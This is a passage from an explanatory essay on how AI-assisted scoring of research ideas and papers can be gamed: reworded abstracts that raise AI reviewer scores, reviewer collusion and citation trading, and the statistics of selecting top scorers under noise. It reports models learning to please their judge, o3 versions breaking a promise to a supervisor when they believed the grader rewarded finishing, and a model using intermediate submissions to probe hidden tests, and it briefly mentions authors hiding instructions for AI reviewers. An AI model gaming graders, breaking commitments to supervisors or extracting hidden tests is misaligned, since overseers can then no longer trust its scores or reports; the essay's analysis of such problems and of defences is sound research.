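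The attack used three styles of rewriting: keeping the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. For about 38% of papers, at least one style produced a statistically significant rise in the score. With three attempts per paper, chance alone would produce such a rise for at most about 15% of papers. Where the attack worked, scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10. If the other papers gained nothing, the average rise across all papers would be about half a point.

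Some of that gain may be deserved, because a clearer abstract makes a paper slightly better. But the AI reviewers also gave higher marks for soundness, which an abstract cannot change, and exaggeration raised scores too. Abstracts written to raise one AI model's scores also raised those given by others, so an author doesn't need to know which model a conference uses.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes similar results for whole papers. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI reviewers sometimes approved of manuscripts that reported no real experiments. These results matter for tests of taste that use an AI judge, and also for forecasts of acceptance, because some of the reviewers who influence acceptance rely on AI.

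### Gaming by the people who settle outcomes

Replicators have a lot of freedom in how they run and judge a study unless someone limits it in advance. SCORE's success rate varied greatly with the criterion for success, so a replicator who chose the criterion after seeing the data could decide many of the bets. A replicator who wanted a true finding to fail could recruit too few people to detect it. There is no well-known case of a replicator doing either to win a bet, but replicators who could also trade would have an obvious motive.

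Researchers and editors have traded citations. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published journals' impact factors (the average number of recent citations per article), suspended four Brazilian journals whose editors had arranged for articles in one journal to cite the others. These citations could raise a journal's impact factor even if its articles were no better.

Reviewers have colluded as well. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman described how a group of researchers had told one another which anonymous conference submissions were theirs, volunteered to review those papers and given them high scores. A forecaster who knew about the group could have earned a high score by honestly predicting the decisions on its papers, but that score would have measured knowledge of the collusion rather than research taste.

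### Why choosing the highest scorer makes gaming worse

Funders and fellowships mostly care about the top of the list, and that is where errors in the scores do most damage. Suppose each idea's score is its true quality plus some noise:

score = quality + noise

If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the quality of the top-scoring idea is on average

best of n by quality × 1 / √(1 + s²)

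standard deviations above the mean, where s is the spread of the noise divided by the spread of quality. The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean if the judge can see quality directly. If the noise has the same spread as quality, s is 1 and the figure falls to 2.5 × 0.71 = 1.8. If gaming triples the noise, it falls to 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.8.

| Spread of noise relative to quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
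|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Equal | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Three times | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Searching through more ideas does little to make up for a gamed score. The highest-scoring of 10,000 ideas with tripled noise is about as good as the highest-scoring of 15 with ordinary noise. Its score will also be far above average, but 90% of that lead comes from noise.

Gaming changes a ranking only if some authors raise their scores more than others. If noise and quality have equal spread, and 10 of the 100 authors inflate their scores by three standard deviations of quality, one of those 10 will nearly always win. The funder is then choosing the best of 10 instead of the best of 100, and the winner's expected quality falls from 1.8 to about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. It falls further if weaker researchers game more because they have more to gain.

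### Training an AI system to please a judge

Training an AI system on a score is a form of selection repeated thousands of times. Scientific Thinker, the idea generator that learns from the citation-trained Scientific Judge, is a good example. It reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up idea, which it also writes as a title and abstract. In training it produces several ideas for each paper, and Scientific Judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

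reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

If an idea beats five of seven rivals, its reward is 5/7, or 0.71. Training then makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely. The average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are, so we can't tell from the reward whether the ideas are improving.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* therefore compared ideas from its trained generator, Scientific Thinker, with those of the same model before training. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea had more potential impact. The larger version of Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of 200 comparisons. On 200 papers published after those used in training, it won 83.0%.

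In a control experiment, the team trained another copy of the generator with a judge that had never learned from citations. This copy's ideas still beat the untrained model's 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% of the time on the later papers. So 60% to 75% of the gain over an even split came without any information about what researchers cite. Some of this may be real improvement, because an ordinary language model can judge research quality to some extent. But some of it probably comes from the generator learning to write ideas that language models rate highly.

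The three voting models can't fully separate the two explanations. They took no part in the training, which protects against quirks peculiar to Scientific Judge, but they may share other preferences with it, as Li and colleagues' results suggest. Suppose a judge's score has three equal and independent parts: quality, a bias that all language models share, and noise specific to that judge. The best of 100 ideas by that score is 1.45 standard deviations above average on each part. A second language model would score that idea 2.9 above average in the same units, and only half of that difference is quality.

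Nobody has reported carrying out Scientific Thinker's ideas. The team acknowledges this and suggests doing so for some of them in future work. The closest evidence is the trial by Si and colleagues, in which researchers carried out ideas from humans and from a different AI system, and the AI system's ideas lost more of their appeal. Scientific Judge also learned from the abstracts of finished papers, so an idea written up like a success may have an advantage over one presented with an honest account of its risks.

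A generator like this could please its judge without any internal representation of the judge. A more capable model may infer what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues reported a test of this on versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

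The model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior far more after further training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

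These were coding tasks in a single training run, with beliefs that the researchers had planted, so they don't show that a model trained to propose research would behave the same way. If it did, its score would be hard to interpret, because a model with good taste and a model that had learned what its judge rewards would give the same answers except where the judge was wrong.

### Defences and their costs

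The strongest protection is an outcome that the people being scored cannot influence. For a replication, this means that an independent laboratory runs the study, with the criterion for success and the sample size fixed in advance. At the earlier estimate of $10,000 each, 100 replications would cost $1 million. This stops authors from getting a good result through persuasion and replicators from choosing a convenient criterion, but it doesn't stop researchers from choosing trivial claims or forecasters from relying on surface cues.

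Random audits make the same money go further. The Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* describes a trial in which 162 social scientists traded on whether published experiments would replicate. The organisers then replicated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Traders with strong views had a reason to act on them, because pushing a price towards either end made a test more likely. But an author who feared a test would have wanted to keep the price in the middle, where the only deterrent was the weak one of two random picks.

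Audits can also look for the gaming itself, but if they are rare, the penalties must be severe. Suppose gaming wins a fellowship worth $50,000, and anyone caught loses it and pays a fine. With a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $950,000 to deter gaming. With a 50% chance, it would only have to exceed $50,000. The higher detection rate is realistic for hidden text, since checking every submission for it takes little work, but not for reworded abstracts, which Li and colleagues consider hard to tell from ordinary editing.

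Organisers can keep one judge out of training and use it only for the final test. If a model's ideas improve greatly according to the training judge but hardly at all according to the reserved one, the difference roughly measures gaming. The reserved judge becomes less useful over time, because each time developers look at its verdicts and adjust their system, they select for its preferences too. Some models speed this up. Højmark and colleagues recount that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions on a task to extract information about the hidden tests. A reserved judge also gives no protection against a bias it shares with the training judge, so a panel of people is a better choice than another language model, though slower and more expensive.

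Combining several proxies limits gaming if each has to be gamed in a different way. If the noise in each score has three times the spread of quality and is independent of the noise in the others, averaging nine scores would reduce the noise to the same spread as quality. The top-scoring idea of 100 would again be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 1.4 if only four scores were averaged. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of polished writing or a famous name, which could raise all the scores at once. The proxies that are hardest to game together also tend to measure different things. SCORE's three measures of credibility were at best weakly correlated, so an average of them would be harder to manipulate but also harder to interpret.

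Funders can discourage trivial claims by rewarding importance as well as replicability. How they combine the two matters. The Psychologist reports a study in which media attention was associated with a higher likelihood of replication failure, perhaps because journalists like surprising findings. Attention alone would therefore be a poor measure of importance, and a funder who added it to a replication score would let publicity make up for weak evidence. Paying for importance only when the finding replicates avoids this:

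| Claim | Importance | Chance of replicating | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.1 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Solid | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Sensational | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

Multiplying replicability by importance favours solid claims, whereas replicability alone would favour trivial ones and importance alone would favour sensational ones. The combined score can also favour a risky project if the possible result is important enough. But someone has to rate importance, which lets fashion, friendship and traded citations influence the score again. Waiting ten years for the ratings would reduce the influence of fashion, but few researchers can wait that long for a reward.

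### Expert judgment can be gamed too

The real alternative to these scores is peer review, not the ideal judge that critics often compare them with. The reviewers who colluded and the editors who traded citations were gaming the existing system. Authors also hide instructions in papers because they expect some reviewers to have an AI write the review.

Expert judgment is also noisy. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their own study, agreement was 0.03 to 0.05 among editors and junior researchers and 0.50 to 0.60 among the models they trained. They see the models' consistency as an advantage. It is one for honest submissions, but it also lets an attacker who finds one weakness exploit it on every submission. Human reviewers who disagree are harder to optimise for, because a phrase that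 impresses one may annoy another.

As calculated earlier, one NeurIPS committee's scores would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average verdict of many committees. If that average counts as quality, a committee that picks the best of 100 ideas gets one about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean (2.5 × 0.77). A cheap automated score could cover 10,000 ideas instead. It would find a better idea than the committee if its noise were less than about 1.7 times the spread of quality, and a worse one if its noise were greater. This comparison could overstate the committee's accuracy, because committees may share mistakes, which would also be in their average verdict.

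The two methods work better together than either does alone. If the automated score with tripled noise picks 100 ideas out of 10,000 and the committee chooses among those, the winner is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. This depends on the committee not falling for the tricks that raise the automated score. If its members have a language model read the shortlist for them, authors who gamed the first stage have a good chance of gaming the second.
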